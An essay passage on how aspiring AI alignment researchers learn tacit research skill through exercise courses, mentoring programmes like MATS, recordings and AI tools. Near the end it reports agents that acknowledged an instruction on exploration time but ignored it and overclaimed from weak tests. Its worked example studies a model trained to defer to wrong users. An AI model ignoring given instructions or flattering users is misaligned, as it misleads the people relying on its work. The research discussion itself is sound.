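Engineering is the part that teachers have packaged best. Each of ARENA's new exercise sets takes one or two days, and several lead the learner through a published experiment. One covers linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. If $x$ is the list of numbers that describes this activity for one sentence, the probe estimates the probability that the sentence is true as

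$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

and training adjusts $w$ and $b$. The learner fills in the missing code and runs it. If a good probe should get about 95% of sentences right and hers gets 52%, barely better than guessing, she knows at once that something is wrong. She may find that she has matched the labels to the wrong sentences. She has made a realistic mistake, noticed it and fixed it with no experienced person present.

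Course exercises work because somebody with more experience has already chosen a question that has an answer, found suitable data and checked that the method works. *How ARENA course material gets made* explains that topics should be active areas of research, and gives the example of causal tracing, an influential technique that the course left out because few people were still working on it. The learner benefits from this judgement but doesn't practise exercising it.

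According to the same post, the writer produces the explanations by working out whatever he does not understand, writing it up for himself, and polishing it later. This is a good defence against mismatched salience. He also puts most of the code into heavily annotated functions, so each step the learner runs is only a few lines long.

Other exercises give less help. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* supplies a small trained network and a starter notebook, and the learner works out how the network does its task, such as counting the distinct symbols in a list of ten. She can test her theory by predicting which lists the network will get wrong. In an older set from Transformer Circuits, readers choose by hand the numbers inside an attention head (a component that moves information between words) so that it carries out a given algorithm. Someone with only a vague idea of how attention works will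 get stuck and find out exactly what she doesn't understand.

Software libraries package skill in another way. TransformerLens and nnsight let a researcher read or change a network's internal activity without writing the underlying code herself, much as a turnkey laser lets its buyer skip the work on the electrodes. Nanda values such tools mainly because they shorten the time between having an idea and seeing a result. A learner who can run ten small experiments a day instead of two has five times as many chances to find out that she is wrong. But the libraries don't help her judge whether an experiment is worth running.

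It is hard to say how much people learn from the notebooks alone. ARENA reports that 29 people who took its course in January and February 2026 rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10 on average, and the 26 who came in May and June rated it 8.8. These ratings measure enjoyment rather than learning, and they come from people who spent five weeks in the same building, while someone who works through the exercises at home has nobody to ask.

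### Looking for a simpler explanation

Once a learner runs her own experiments, she no longer has a notebook with expected results to check hers against. Nanda says that one of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he can see a "simple and boring explanation" which nobody tested. He guesses that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers were not sceptical enough. He also thinks telling people to try harder does little good, because "insufficient skepticism doesn't feel like insufficient skepticism from the inside." His guides therefore contain specific checks. An invented experiment shows how much these checks can help a beginner.

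A researcher trains a language model on conversations in which the assistant is very agreeable. She wants to know whether this makes it defer to users who are wrong. She writes 400 questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and has a second language model grade whether each reply goes along with it. The grader flags 48 replies (12%) before training and 120 (30%) after. She concludes that the model has learned to defer.

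She starts with chance, the most boring explanation. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times0.88}{400}+\frac{0.30\times0.70}{400}}\approx 0.028$$

so the rise of 18 percentage points is more than six standard errors. Nanda advises people who are exploring to doubt any result with a p-value above 0.001, and hers is far below that. Next she considers whether any extra training would have had the same effect. She trains another copy of the model on ordinary conversations, and the grader flags 13% of its replies. So far she has needed only the written advice and some statistics.

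Then she follows Nanda's advice to read random examples, picking 40 flagged replies from before training and 40 from after. All 40 from before training endorse the wrong answer outright. Of the 40 from after, 16 endorse it outright, 18 say something like "you may well be right" without correcting the user, and 6 are polite corrections that the grader flagged by mistake. If she counts only outright endorsements, the rate after training is $120\times\frac{16}{40}=48$ replies in 400, or 12%, and the effect disappears. If she also counts the vague replies, the rate is 102 in 400, or 25.5%.

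The instruction to read random examples does not settle which count is right, so she has to decide what she meant by "defer". She eventually decides to count the vague replies, because a user who received one would probably go on believing the wrong answer. The rule is sensible, and she could have written it down in advance if she had known she would need it.

Three simple explanations remain on her list, and she has four hours left. She follows Nanda's advice to choose whatever gives the most information per unit of time, so she divides each explanation's chance of being correct by the hours it would take to check. She doesn't know which is more likely, so she gives each a 10% chance. A colleague who has run many such experiments makes different guesses.

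| Possible explanation | Hours to check | Her guess | Her guess per hour | Colleague's guess | Colleague's guess per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some test questions were in the training data | 1 | 10% | 10 | 1% | 1 |
| The trained model received its prompts in the wrong format | 2 | 10% | 5 | 4% | 2 |
| The trained model writes short replies that leave out corrections | 4 | 10% | 2.5 | 40% | 10 |

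She checks the training data and the format, finds nothing wrong, and runs out of time before she can check the length of the replies. She writes up her result, believing she has been careful. The colleague would have started with length. He has noticed that replies average 40 words in the agreeable conversations and 150 in the ordinary ones. When he asks the original model to answer in 40 words or fewer and applies her counting rule, 24% of the replies leave the user's mistake uncorrected. Short replies alone account for 12 points of the 13.5-point increase. Her comparison with ordinary training could not have shown this, because the ordinary conversations had long replies.

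Both of them followed the same written rule. The colleague did better because he had better numbers to put into it, and he got them from experience. (He still has to judge what his finding means. The trained model really does leave more users misinformed, so a developer might care about the result even though the model has not learned to defer.)

Some of what he knows would be easy to write down. A guide could say "compare the length of the replies" and even give the odds. Nanda does this for p-values, quoting a study of 103 attempts to replicate psychology findings. About 74% of findings with p-values of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. A beginner with similar figures for the common mistakes in alignment experiments would not have to assign 10% to everything.

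No list of alternative explanations would be complete. Nanda says that while researchers are still exploring, they should usually think the most likely explanation is "something I haven't thought of yet". This is good advice, but researchers can't learn from it what to test. Nanda himself once predicted which algorithm a small network would learn before he had the key evidence, and the evidence then fitted his prediction. Later work showed that the network was doing something else.

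### Why research taste is slow to learn

The colleague's 40% is a small piece of research taste. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, the opening post of the sequence of the same name, Nanda applies the term to every stage of a project, including telling an interesting anomaly from a boring one and deciding which findings to report. He thinks people learn it by trying things, predicting the results and seeing where they were wrong, and that a mentor can speed this up by supplying "supervised data", meaning examples that come with the right answer.

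Someone who is debugging may get an answer twenty times a day, whereas someone who needs three months to test a research idea gets four a year. The answers about ideas are also less informative. Imagine that good ideas succeed half the time, bad ones succeed one time in five, and a beginner thinks her idea is as likely to be good as bad. She works on it for three months and it fails. The probability that it was a good idea is now

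$$\frac{0.5\times0.5}{0.5\times0.5+0.5\times0.8}\approx 0.38$$

After three months of work, her estimate has dropped only from 50% to 38%. If four ideas of the same kind all failed, it would take her a year to get it down to 13%. These odds are reasonable, given that Carlini says he starts perhaps five times as many papers as he finishes, and he thought every one of them was a good idea.

Taste matters so much partly because a project depends on several decisions. If five decisions all have to be right, a researcher who gets each one right 80% of the time will succeed in about 33% of her projects, and one who gets each right 60% of the time will succeed in about 8%. In real projects, a bad decision is less damaging because researchers can correct it, but a modest difference in judgement can still produce a large difference in results.

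### Choosing a problem and giving one up

The written advice is thinnest on choosing problems. Nanda promised a post on it and shared a draft, but by early 2026 the published sequence didn't include one. Carlini writes that researchers with good taste feel drawn to certain solutions "before they can fully articulate why". He finds taste hard to teach, and says in summary that people develop it by practising research and paying attention to what works.

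He does offer a more concrete test. Before he starts a project, he sometimes writes the conclusion he would reach if every experiment went perfectly, and he drops the project if that conclusion would only repeat the results. The researcher with the agreeable model could try this. If she wrote "Agreeable training raised the rate from 12% to 25.5%", she would only be repeating a result. A conclusion that gives readers something to do would be "Developers who train models to please users should check whether the replies have become too short to correct mistakes". She could write that without help, but she would need to know the field to tell whether developers already make that check.

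Carlini also looks for areas where he keeps wondering why everyone is doing something obviously wrong. This helped him with membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The early methods made no sense to him, so he stopped thinking about them, and he later developed a simpler approach before reading the rest of the literature closely. Beginners often feel that everyone else is wrong too, but usually because they have misunderstood something, so Carlini's readers may not have as good a reason to trust the feeling as he did.

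Much of the advice comes in opposing pairs. Carlini tells his readers to read all the papers and then to ignore them, and he warns that people who ignore them may spend months reinventing what already exists. Nanda says some researchers stay too long on one line of work and need to move on, while others wait for the perfect opportunity and need to start. He tells readers to follow the half that applies to them, since "you probably know which failure mode you tend towards." A beginner may well not know. Like Ryle's chess player, she has learned sound maxims but has to judge for herself which one applies.

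The advice on when to stop is more precise. Carlini recommends starting with the part of a project that is most likely to fail, because starting with the parts one knows how to do is comforting but useless. If a project has two parts that take a month each, one with a 90% chance of working and the other with a 30% chance, a researcher who starts with the safe part will spend $1+0.9=1.9$ months on average before finishing or giving up. Starting with the risky part reduces the average to $1+0.3=1.3$ months. Her chance of success is 27% either way, so changing the order saves more than two weeks on average, but she again has to know which part is the risky one.

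Carlini would also abandon a mediocre paper that is 90% finished if something a hundred times more important came along. If both papers take the same total effort and the mediocre one is worth 1, the last tenth of the effort would yield 1 if spent finishing it and 10 if spent on the important paper. Switching is therefore worthwhile if there is more than a one in ten chance that the new idea is as good as it looks. Carlini warns that it is remarkably hard to judge a paper's importance in advance, and that new ideas always seem more exciting than old ones. A beginner who relied on the calculation alone might keep switching and never finish anything.

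### Writing up, and what gets left out

Writing up research is much easier to learn from a guide. Nanda tells researchers to reduce a project to one to three claims, and Carlini allows only one idea. Nanda suggests spending about equal time on the abstract, the introduction, the figures, and everything else combined, because readers divide their time in roughly the same way. Carlini writes for himself six months earlier, when he knew the field but had not yet had the idea.

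Feedback is also quick. A student can give her abstract to a friend and ask what the paper claims. If the friend gets it wrong, she can rewrite the abstract that afternoon. She will have more trouble deciding when to stop experimenting and start writing, which Nanda calls a matter of taste. He recommends listing everything the project has taught her and asking how comfortable she would be defending each item.

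Nanda observes that by the time researchers write up their work, they have a great deal of tacit knowledge, as well as loose ends and lines of work that led nowhere. Since readers will remember only a few sentences, he advises researchers to move much of the detail to an appendix or leave it out. This is good advice for making claims understood. But if the colleague had written the paper about the agreeable model, he would probably have reported that short replies explained most of the effect and left out how he came to suspect them, so a student who wanted to know that would have to ask him.

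## What have mentored alignment researchers learned that the guides left out?

In 2021 Aysajan, a business-school academic in Canada with a doctorate in operations research, asked on LessWrong whether anyone would take him on as an apprentice. He wanted to do original work on AI but had nobody nearby to guide him. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, agreed and described the arrangement in *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021).

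Wentworth preferred training someone to searching for a ready-made colleague. If one candidate in ten has each skill he needs, and the skills are unrelated, he has to test about $10^k$ people to find one with $k$ of them, or 10,000 people for four skills. Training one person in four skills should take about four times as long as training her in one, provided that learning one doesn't make another harder. He also thought many of the skills were "illegible", meaning so ingrained that a teacher would not think to mention them. He expected to teach these by demonstrating, letting the apprentice try, and giving feedback, ideally every day.

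Wentworth and Aysajan worked mainly on problems outside alignment, which Wentworth considered too hard to practise on. One textbook derives the rules of probability from a set of assumptions, and Aysajan looked for other systems that satisfy the same assumptions. Wentworth had him read Wikipedia's lists of unsolved problems and a university's entire course catalogue. They spent several days on writing exercises, and a couple on how to model a change in India's farm subsidies, which Aysajan was already researching. To find hard problems for him, they asked which science-fiction technologies or magic powers he would like to have.

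When a reader asked how he taught, Wentworth said a mentor provides two kinds of help. The first covers things a learner could get from a textbook or a project, but learns faster with a mentor. He sees her go wrong, points it out and explains the general pattern so that she can recognise it next time. He has to judge how long to leave her stuck, since she also needs to learn to direct herself. The second covers things the mentor doesn't notice or can't explain. He can only demonstrate and have her try, and she may improve without either of them being able to say what changed.

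Wentworth had set no measures of success because he expected success to be obvious. He later wrote that the practice on hard problems never "really properly got going". He blamed himself for giving Aysajan too much freedom over what to work on and for spending a lot of the early time choosing problems. They had also covered a lot of technical material before Wentworth realised that Aysajan lacked the more basic skill of working from a typical concrete example of an idea. He now thinks this skill greatly increases what a person gets from technical study.

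This is a clear case of mismatched salience. Wentworth had not thought to teach the skill, and Aysajan could not have asked for it. Once Wentworth noticed the gap, he could write exercises to fill it. He had tried about half of the exercises in a later guide with Aysajan, and he designed many of the others to address difficulties he noticed while they worked together. So at least some of what he had put in the second class belonged in the first, and he had to work with a learner to find that out.

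One apprentice is too few to show whether the method works. A reader of Wentworth's post reported that his apprentice, in a different field, had become world-class, but he had chosen that person more selectively. Another LessWrong writer copied the idea and called the first attempt a disaster for most of the apprentices.

### What fellows say they gained from MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a research fellowship, mentors people on a much larger scale, placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort.

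In 2024 MATS surveyed people from its first four programmes, and 72 of them, or 46%, replied. Of these, 72% said mentors were either the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. The less valuable mentors generally had little time for their fellows or little experience of mentoring. One respondent got the most from "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers", which was how they had built up an understanding of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Another gained a better picture of the field by "osmosis", from seminars, peers, other mentors and people at parties.

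The first respondent could have learned about the transformer from a published paper, so the benefit may mainly have been learning it faster. The second describes something closer to interactional expertise and couldn't attribute it to particular people. This fits the high rating for peers and Feldon's finding that postdocs' participation in laboratory discussions predicted students' progress, while nothing the students' supervisors did predicted it.

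After the winter programme of 2023–24, MATS asked fellows how much they had improved on a ten-point scale. They reported average gains of 1.93 points in breadth of knowledge, 1.53 in technical depth and 1.35 in research taste. The smallest gain was in taste, the skill for which a mentor should matter most. Taste may be slow to learn even with a mentor. People are also poor judges of their own taste, since they assess it with the same judgement they are trying to improve.

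The survey of late 2025 asked what had produced the programme's effects. MATS received 123 replies, and the answers were as follows.

| What alumni credited | Number of respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

Skill is the most common single answer in these figures, but the résumé, the connections and the reference together received more than twice as many mentions, 75 in all. MATS's own commentary concludes that connections and credentials dominate and that alumni named skill less often, which is true only when those three answers are combined. Career outcomes may therefore not show whether mentors pass on tacit knowledge, because alumni credit much of their success to other things.

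These figures cover only people who chose to reply, and including the others could change them substantially. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents were doing alignment research. If the 72 respondents were 46% of those surveyed, about 157 people were surveyed, and the share doing alignment research could be between 36% (if none of the others were) and 90% (if all of them were). MATS does not give a response rate for 2025. In its call for applications for summer 2026, it says that it has trained 446 fellows and that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security. If the 2025 survey went to all 446, about 28% replied.

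The job categories in the 2025 analysis are a reason for caution too. It places 94% of the 18 respondents from one recent cohort at AI safety organisations and 100% at frontier laboratories. Either the categories overlap heavily or somebody made a mistake in the coding.

### How does this compare with an exercise course?

ARENA gives some idea of what people can learn without a research mentor. Its participants work through exercises in pairs, with help from teaching assistants, and finish with a short project. At the end of the course in early 2026, which had four weeks of teaching, 29 people estimated that learning the material alone would have taken them 9.4 weeks on average. The 26 people on the next course, which had five weeks of teaching, estimated 9.6 weeks.

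On these estimates, the course roughly halves the time. The participants were guessing, since none had learned the whole course alone, but they evidently thought it could be done. One told ARENA that the main benefit was not faster learning but "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". That benefit is real but has nothing to do with tacit knowledge, and a friend who checked the exercises each week might provide much of it.

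Participants on the second course rated their confidence in building a PPO agent at 2.9 out of 10 beforehand and 7.6 afterwards. This 4.7-point gain isn't comparable to the 1.35 that MATS fellows reported for research taste, because it is a change in confidence about one specific task that the course teaches, while the fellows gave a single estimate of their improvement in a broad ability.

Experience in both programmes suggests that people value company whether or not they have a mentor. ARENA's two groups rated the London office they shared with AI safety organisations at 9.9 and 9.4 out of 10. The second group repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners, which they would have missed by doing the exercises at home. Similarly, after working with both Aysajan and MATS teams, Wentworth thought that about three people working full-time on the same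 problems in one room stayed much more focused than people in other arrangements, for the same amount of his attention.

A few MATS alumni thought they would have gained more from other training. One thought they would probably have improved more as an engineer by staying in a machine-learning job, where the technical problems were harder. Another attended in 2023 but would have preferred to wait a year, having since learned more machine learning at ARENA. This suggests doing ARENA's exercises before working with a mentor, so that the mentor's limited time goes to what the exercises don't teach.

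### Researchers who taught themselves

Some researchers had no mentor in alignment because the field barely existed when they started. Eliezer Yudkowsky was already writing about how to make advanced AI safe in the early 2000s, and he never attended high school or college. Like the laboratory that built the first TEA laser, he had nobody to copy. His long series of essays on reasoning, the Sequences, later drew many readers into the field. One MATS alumnus called the fellowship the most significant event of their life "besides reading the sequences".

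Other careers are harder to classify. Chris Olah, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, has no university degree, but he worked for several years among experienced machine-learning researchers at Google. Wentworth prepared for alignment by working on other kinds of problems, and he mentions no mentor of his own in his account of the apprenticeship. He was, however, publishing his ideas on a forum where other researchers could correct them.

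These cases show that some people can become alignment researchers without an apprenticeship. They don't show how often a beginner working alone succeeds, because people who gave up after a year of solitary reading rarely appear in histories of the field. In the 2024 MATS survey, 29% of respondents were conducting alignment research independently, but all of them had worked with mentors first. One alum described independent research as "incredibly grueling and lonesome".

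Unsuccessful applicants might be more informative. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. They did better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them passed the early stages of selection. Most had presumably been rejected before, so some may have improved without MATS. But those who had come close were probably the most likely to reapply.

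### Selection and the other things mentors provide

MATS made offers to about 120 of those 2,200 applicants, or roughly one in 18. Many of the people it accepted would have done well anyway. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have come without a stipend, and Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without a programme. At ARENA, six of the 26 people on the second course finished with full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before it began.

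Thomas-Walters, who evaluates programmes professionally, audited 17 training schemes, including MATS and ARENA. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them relied on asking participants. In the MATS survey, for example, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. "Possibly" is a weak claim, and only 8% said MATS had made a publication much better.

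Ryan Kidd of MATS has argued that many rejected applicants are very capable and can't find better options, and that independent research is worse for them. He suggests comparing fellows with junior researchers who get funding, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor there. This comparison is a reasonable way to judge whether MATS is worth running, but it is less useful for finding out what mentors teach, because those researchers also lack other support that MATS provides. MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, meals and a research manager.

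The mentor also often supplies the problem. Suppose a mentor has spent ten years learning which questions are worth asking, and gives one of his best to a fellow. She works on it carefully and publishes a good paper. The paper reflects his taste in problems, and she may be no better than before at finding the next one. Aysajan, by contrast, had to look for problems before he was ready. A fellow's publications during the programme are therefore poor evidence that she has acquired the mentor's judgement, though her later independent work would be better evidence.

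Mentors' ratings of their fellows are limited in a different way, because they can't show which part of the skill a fellow has learned. MATS (2026) found that the four scores rise and fall together, and that a single overall impression accounts for 60–70% of the variation in them. A mentor who likes a fellow's engineering may also be rating her judgement generously.

The German dismissals of 1933 still suggest that good teachers make a large difference to research students, and they are much better evidence than any alumni survey. The surveys are reasonable evidence that fellows value working with experienced people and one another, and that some believe they absorbed ways of thinking they couldn't easily have read about. How much of their later success came from this is unknown.

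### Inheriting a mentor's blind spots

A fellow who quickly absorbs her mentor's worldview will absorb its mistakes too. This could be especially harmful in alignment research, where experts disagree about basic questions and may wait years to learn who was right. Suppose each of five researchers has a 30% chance of overlooking a serious flaw in a popular method. If they learned separately, the chance that all five overlook it is $0.3^5$, or about 0.2%. If they all took their opinion of the method from one mentor, who also had a 30% chance of overlooking the flaw, the chance is 30%.

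A reader of MATS's report on the winter of 2023–24 thought that the field had come to see policy and governance as more important, but that MATS had been slower to change. The reader worried that its mentors, culture and selection process might therefore produce a disproportionate number of fellows who wanted to join the companies training the largest models. One alumnus said they probably would not have gone into technical research without MATS, and was less than 70% sure that the change was for the better.

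MATS has tried to guard against this when it chooses mentors. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, while MATS expected to accept 80. MATS wanted to base its choices on what experts with a range of views thought of different research directions. This should prevent one person's opinion from dominating, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share. By summer 2026, applicants could also choose policy, governance or theory.

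Fellows also hear from people other than their mentors. A fellow who discusses her mentor's opinions over lunch with fellows from other teams will quickly find out which opinions are controversial. Fellows rated their peers highly, which suggests that such conversations are common, though MATS did not ask what they were about. In the study of future prizewinners, the most successful students had worked on different topics from their mentors, so it is possible to learn from a mentor without copying their agenda.

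Written guides can also narrow a field, since thousands of people may work from the same list of problems. A list can remain available after its author's opinion changes, as Nanda's list of open problems did, whereas a fellow on his team would have heard about the change at once. A mentor's mistakes may be harder to spot than an author's, though, because nobody outside the team can read and criticise unstated habits.

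### A comparison that would isolate tacit skill

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were just accepted with those who just missed. If a programme accepts everyone who scores at least $c$, people on either side of the line should be nearly equal in ability, so a sudden jump in later outcomes at $c$ would be the programme's effect:

$$\tau=\lim_{s\downarrow c}E[Y\mid S=s]-\lim_{s\uparrow c}E[Y\mid S=s]$$

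Here $S$ is the application score and $Y$ is an outcome, such as whether the person works full-time on AI safety eighteen months later. Programmes already have the scores, and much of the outcome data is public. The method works best if selectors can't reliably tell similar candidates apart, and there is some evidence that they can't. Thomas-Walters's audit cites a set of ratings of 60 junior researchers in which the two who later did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

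The method would suit MATS poorly. Mentors rank their own applicants, so there is no single passing score, and many people who narrowly miss one cohort apply to the next. Someone who works for another programme, ML4Good, also noted that it exists mainly for its best few participants, whom the comparison would leave out. Most importantly for the question of tacit knowledge, $\tau$ measures the programme's total effect, so a fellow who got her job through a reference counts the same as one who learned to distrust a suspicious result.

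To separate them, a programme could vary only the kind of contact. Mentors would choose their fellows as usual, and everyone would get the same stipend, computing budget, guides and kind of project. For the first four weeks, the programme would assign fellows at random to one of three groups:

- Fellows in the *guides* group work without a mentor.
- Fellows in the *questions* group may also send the mentor written questions, and he replies in writing.
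- Fellows in the *contact* group get the same number of the mentor's hours, but spend them working beside him.

Everyone would get ordinary mentoring after a test at the end of the fourth week. The groups would need separate rooms, or the fellows would teach each other over lunch.

The test should use unpublished results from finished projects, where later work has shown which results were real. For each result, a fellow gives the probability that it will hold up and names the first check she would run. If she gives 90% to a result that turns out to be false, her squared error is $0.9^2=0.81$, compared with 0.25 if she had given 50%. She could also rank several project proposals that a laboratory has already tried. The markers would not know which group she was in, and neither her résumé nor her mentor's reference could affect the score.

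If the questions group did better than the guides group, this would suggest that the guides had left out things a mentor could put into words when asked. If the contact group did better still, that would be better evidence that fellows had learned something the mentor's written answers did not convey, by watching him and being corrected. He might still be able to write it down, as Wentworth did with his exercises, but he would have to notice it first.

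A study of one cohort could detect only a large effect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, a study needs roughly $16/d^2$ people in each. With 120 fellows in three groups of 40, the smallest difference it could reliably detect is about 0.63 standard deviations. Combining several cohorts, or several programmes that use the same test, could reveal smaller differences. Four weeks may also be too short to change anyone's research taste, so a null result would not be conclusive.

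Mentors might refuse to take part. In the discussion of the audit, Kidd objected to a randomised trial of admission on the grounds that very capable AI may be only a few years away and MATS could not risk accepting weaker fellows in the meantime. The design here does not change selection, but mentors would have to hold back for four weeks from people they have chosen to work with.

The same test could measure inherited blind spots if it included some results that the mentor had judged wrongly at first. If the contact group did better than the others on most cases but worse on these, its fellows would have learned both his judgement and his mistakes.

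## Can recordings, worked examples or AI systems replace close contact?

Most people who want a mentor in alignment research can't get one. MATS, for example, turns away the great majority of its applicants. Videos, worked examples and AI systems that answer questions could reach everyone who wants a mentor. A recording can show details that the researcher would not have thought to write down, but it can't correct a viewer who misunderstands them. An AI system can correct her if she shows it the relevant part of her work and its judgment is better than hers.

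### A library of examples

In his essay "Scaling tacit knowledge", José Luis Ricón, who writes the blog Nintil, accepts that experts can't put most of their skill into words, but he thinks learners could acquire it faster from a large library of expert performances, each with its context. To learn how to interview job candidates, for instance, someone would watch a few dozen hours of an expert's interviews instead of reading the expert's rules. Ricón expects the same method to work for designing studies and finding research problems, if the expert adds a running commentary. He calls this a hypothesis that needs testing and offers only indirect evidence for it.

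Ricón's best evidence comes from languages. Some people report learning a language without ever talking to another speaker, and he mentions someone who went from nothing to near-native Japanese in 18 months. But these reports come from people who succeeded, and Ricón points out that humans may be specially equipped to learn languages. Language learners also get some correction, because a learner who misreads a word will soon meet a sentence in which her guess makes no sense. But if she watches a recording of a researcher abandoning an experiment and wrongly concludes that he was bored with it, the rest of the recording may not show her the mistake.

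Ricón also gives the example of a cook who may not be able to say exactly how she knows that a quiche is done. Someone who watches her bake many of them can still learn to tell, because the signs are visible on the quiche. By contrast, Ricón says that a video of someone meditating would teach very little. Research falls somewhere in between, since a viewer can see the code, logs and graphs but not how the researcher interprets them.

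Chess players can see the whole position on the board, and they have had centuries to develop ways of teaching the game. Yet Ricón, after looking for one, doesn't think there is a training method that can bring a beginner to the level of Magnus Carlsen, one of the strongest players in history, within a few months. That is an extreme standard, but it suggests that even if a good library lets people learn without a master, learning may still take years.

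Ricón's experience helping to design Rejuvenome, a large study of ageing in mice, gives some indication of how much contact adds. He started from the published papers, and conversations with researchers then filled many gaps. For example, papers on one breed had used only female mice without explaining why, and the researchers told him they had thought the males would be too aggressive. This affects the design, because aggressive males need separate cages. But after many conversations, the study still looked very similar to his original plan. He thinks most of what he learned was explicit knowledge that nobody had published, and that the tacit part was knowing which questions to ask.

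### Recorded sessions and research journals

Some alignment researchers have published their work in progress. Nanda has posted videos of himself working on interpretability problems, and Thomas Kwa has published a research journal on LessWrong. These records can include what a paper leaves out, such as dead ends, the order of a researcher's checks, and how long the researcher spent on an idea before dropping it. A journal could have recorded how the colleague came to suspect that short replies explained the agreeable model's behaviour.

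Video seems best suited to habits that neither the expert nor the learner has noticed. Checkhov hung his crystal on a short thread, and a camera would have recorded this even if he had never mentioned it, though the viewer would still have had to pick out the thread from everything else on the screen. A journal is more prone to mismatched salience, because the writer decides what to record.

Neither will capture something invisible that nobody knows about. Ricón describes the case of Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons. When the United States tried to make it again after some decades, the work took years and cost millions of dollars, even though the new team had the original instructions and could talk to people who had worked on the project. The original process had depended on an impurity that the first team didn't know about, and a film of them at work would presumably not have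 shown it.

A recording's greater weakness is that it can't correct the viewer. She can partly make up for this by pausing before each decision, writing down what she would do next, and comparing her answer with what the researcher did. This would give her some of the "supervised data" that Nanda says a mentor supplies. If she spent an hour on each of a hundred finished projects, she would see as many outcomes as in 25 years of her own work at three months a project.

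The library would have to include failures. Carlini abandons most of the papers he starts, but a library based on published work would contain mostly successes. If 95 of its 100 projects had worked, a student could be right 95% of the time by always predicting success, without learning anything. Ricón makes a related point about PCR, a standard technique for copying DNA. He thinks watching someone do it properly is better than reading about it, and watching someone fail, explain the mistake and fix it is better still. Even then, the viewer learns only how the expert's choice turned out, not whether her own would have worked better.

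### Novices with chatbots in a laboratory

Unlike a recording or a worked example, a chatbot can reply to a learner. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether using one helps people acquire practical skills. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of biology tasks. All of them could use search engines, articles and YouTube, and a randomly assigned group could also use the leading language models of the time. Nobody had an experienced person to help, so the trial can't show whether a chatbot is as good as a mentor.

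| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and language models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three main tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Completed the cell-culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The groups differed by one person on the main outcome. In cell culture (growing cells and keeping them alive), the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, though it met that standard among people who attended nearly every session. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped a great deal or done slight harm. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds on the main tasks.

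More than half of the internet-only group, who worked without the models, succeeded at cell culture. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard for them because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. But participants could try as often as they liked, and a beginner can tell from dying cells that something is wrong.

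Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues plausibly suggest that demonstration may convey this kind of skill better than text. But everyone had access to both video and text, so the trial was not a controlled comparison of the two, and people may not know which source taught them most. To compare them directly, an experimenter would have to give one group a video of a procedure and another group a written protocol for it, then score their results.

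People who had the models also lost some confidence in them between weeks two and eight, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Heavier users did no better at cell culture than lighter users. Hong and colleagues think novices may not have recognised wrong answers or known what to ask next. If so, mismatched salience can occur even when the expert is an AI system that novices can ask any number of questions.

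Models have improved a lot since then. A beginner in alignment research is also in a better position than these novices, because she works on a computer and can give a model her code, data and logs. She doesn't have to notice a problem and describe it before the model can help.

### Research with a score and research without one

A model can teach research taste only if it has research taste itself. Two studies from the summer of 2026 gave research projects to agents built on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got very different results.

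Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the main questions from two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet public. They gave an agent six days to work on each question, with $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. A researcher from each original team then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

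The reviewers thought the agents had started with reasonable ideas, much like their own early ones. But the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways to detect unusual data from a model's internal activity, and when they failed, it concluded that no such method would work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents had acknowledged the instruction on how long to explore, but neither followed it.

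AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But the AI reviewers listed the fatal objections alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded to both by adding caveats. Like Ryle's chess player, the agents had sound advice but couldn't tell which part of it mattered most. A good supervisor would have told them which objection was fatal and sent them back to the beginning.

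This evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were grading, and each had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace. They repeated one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures.

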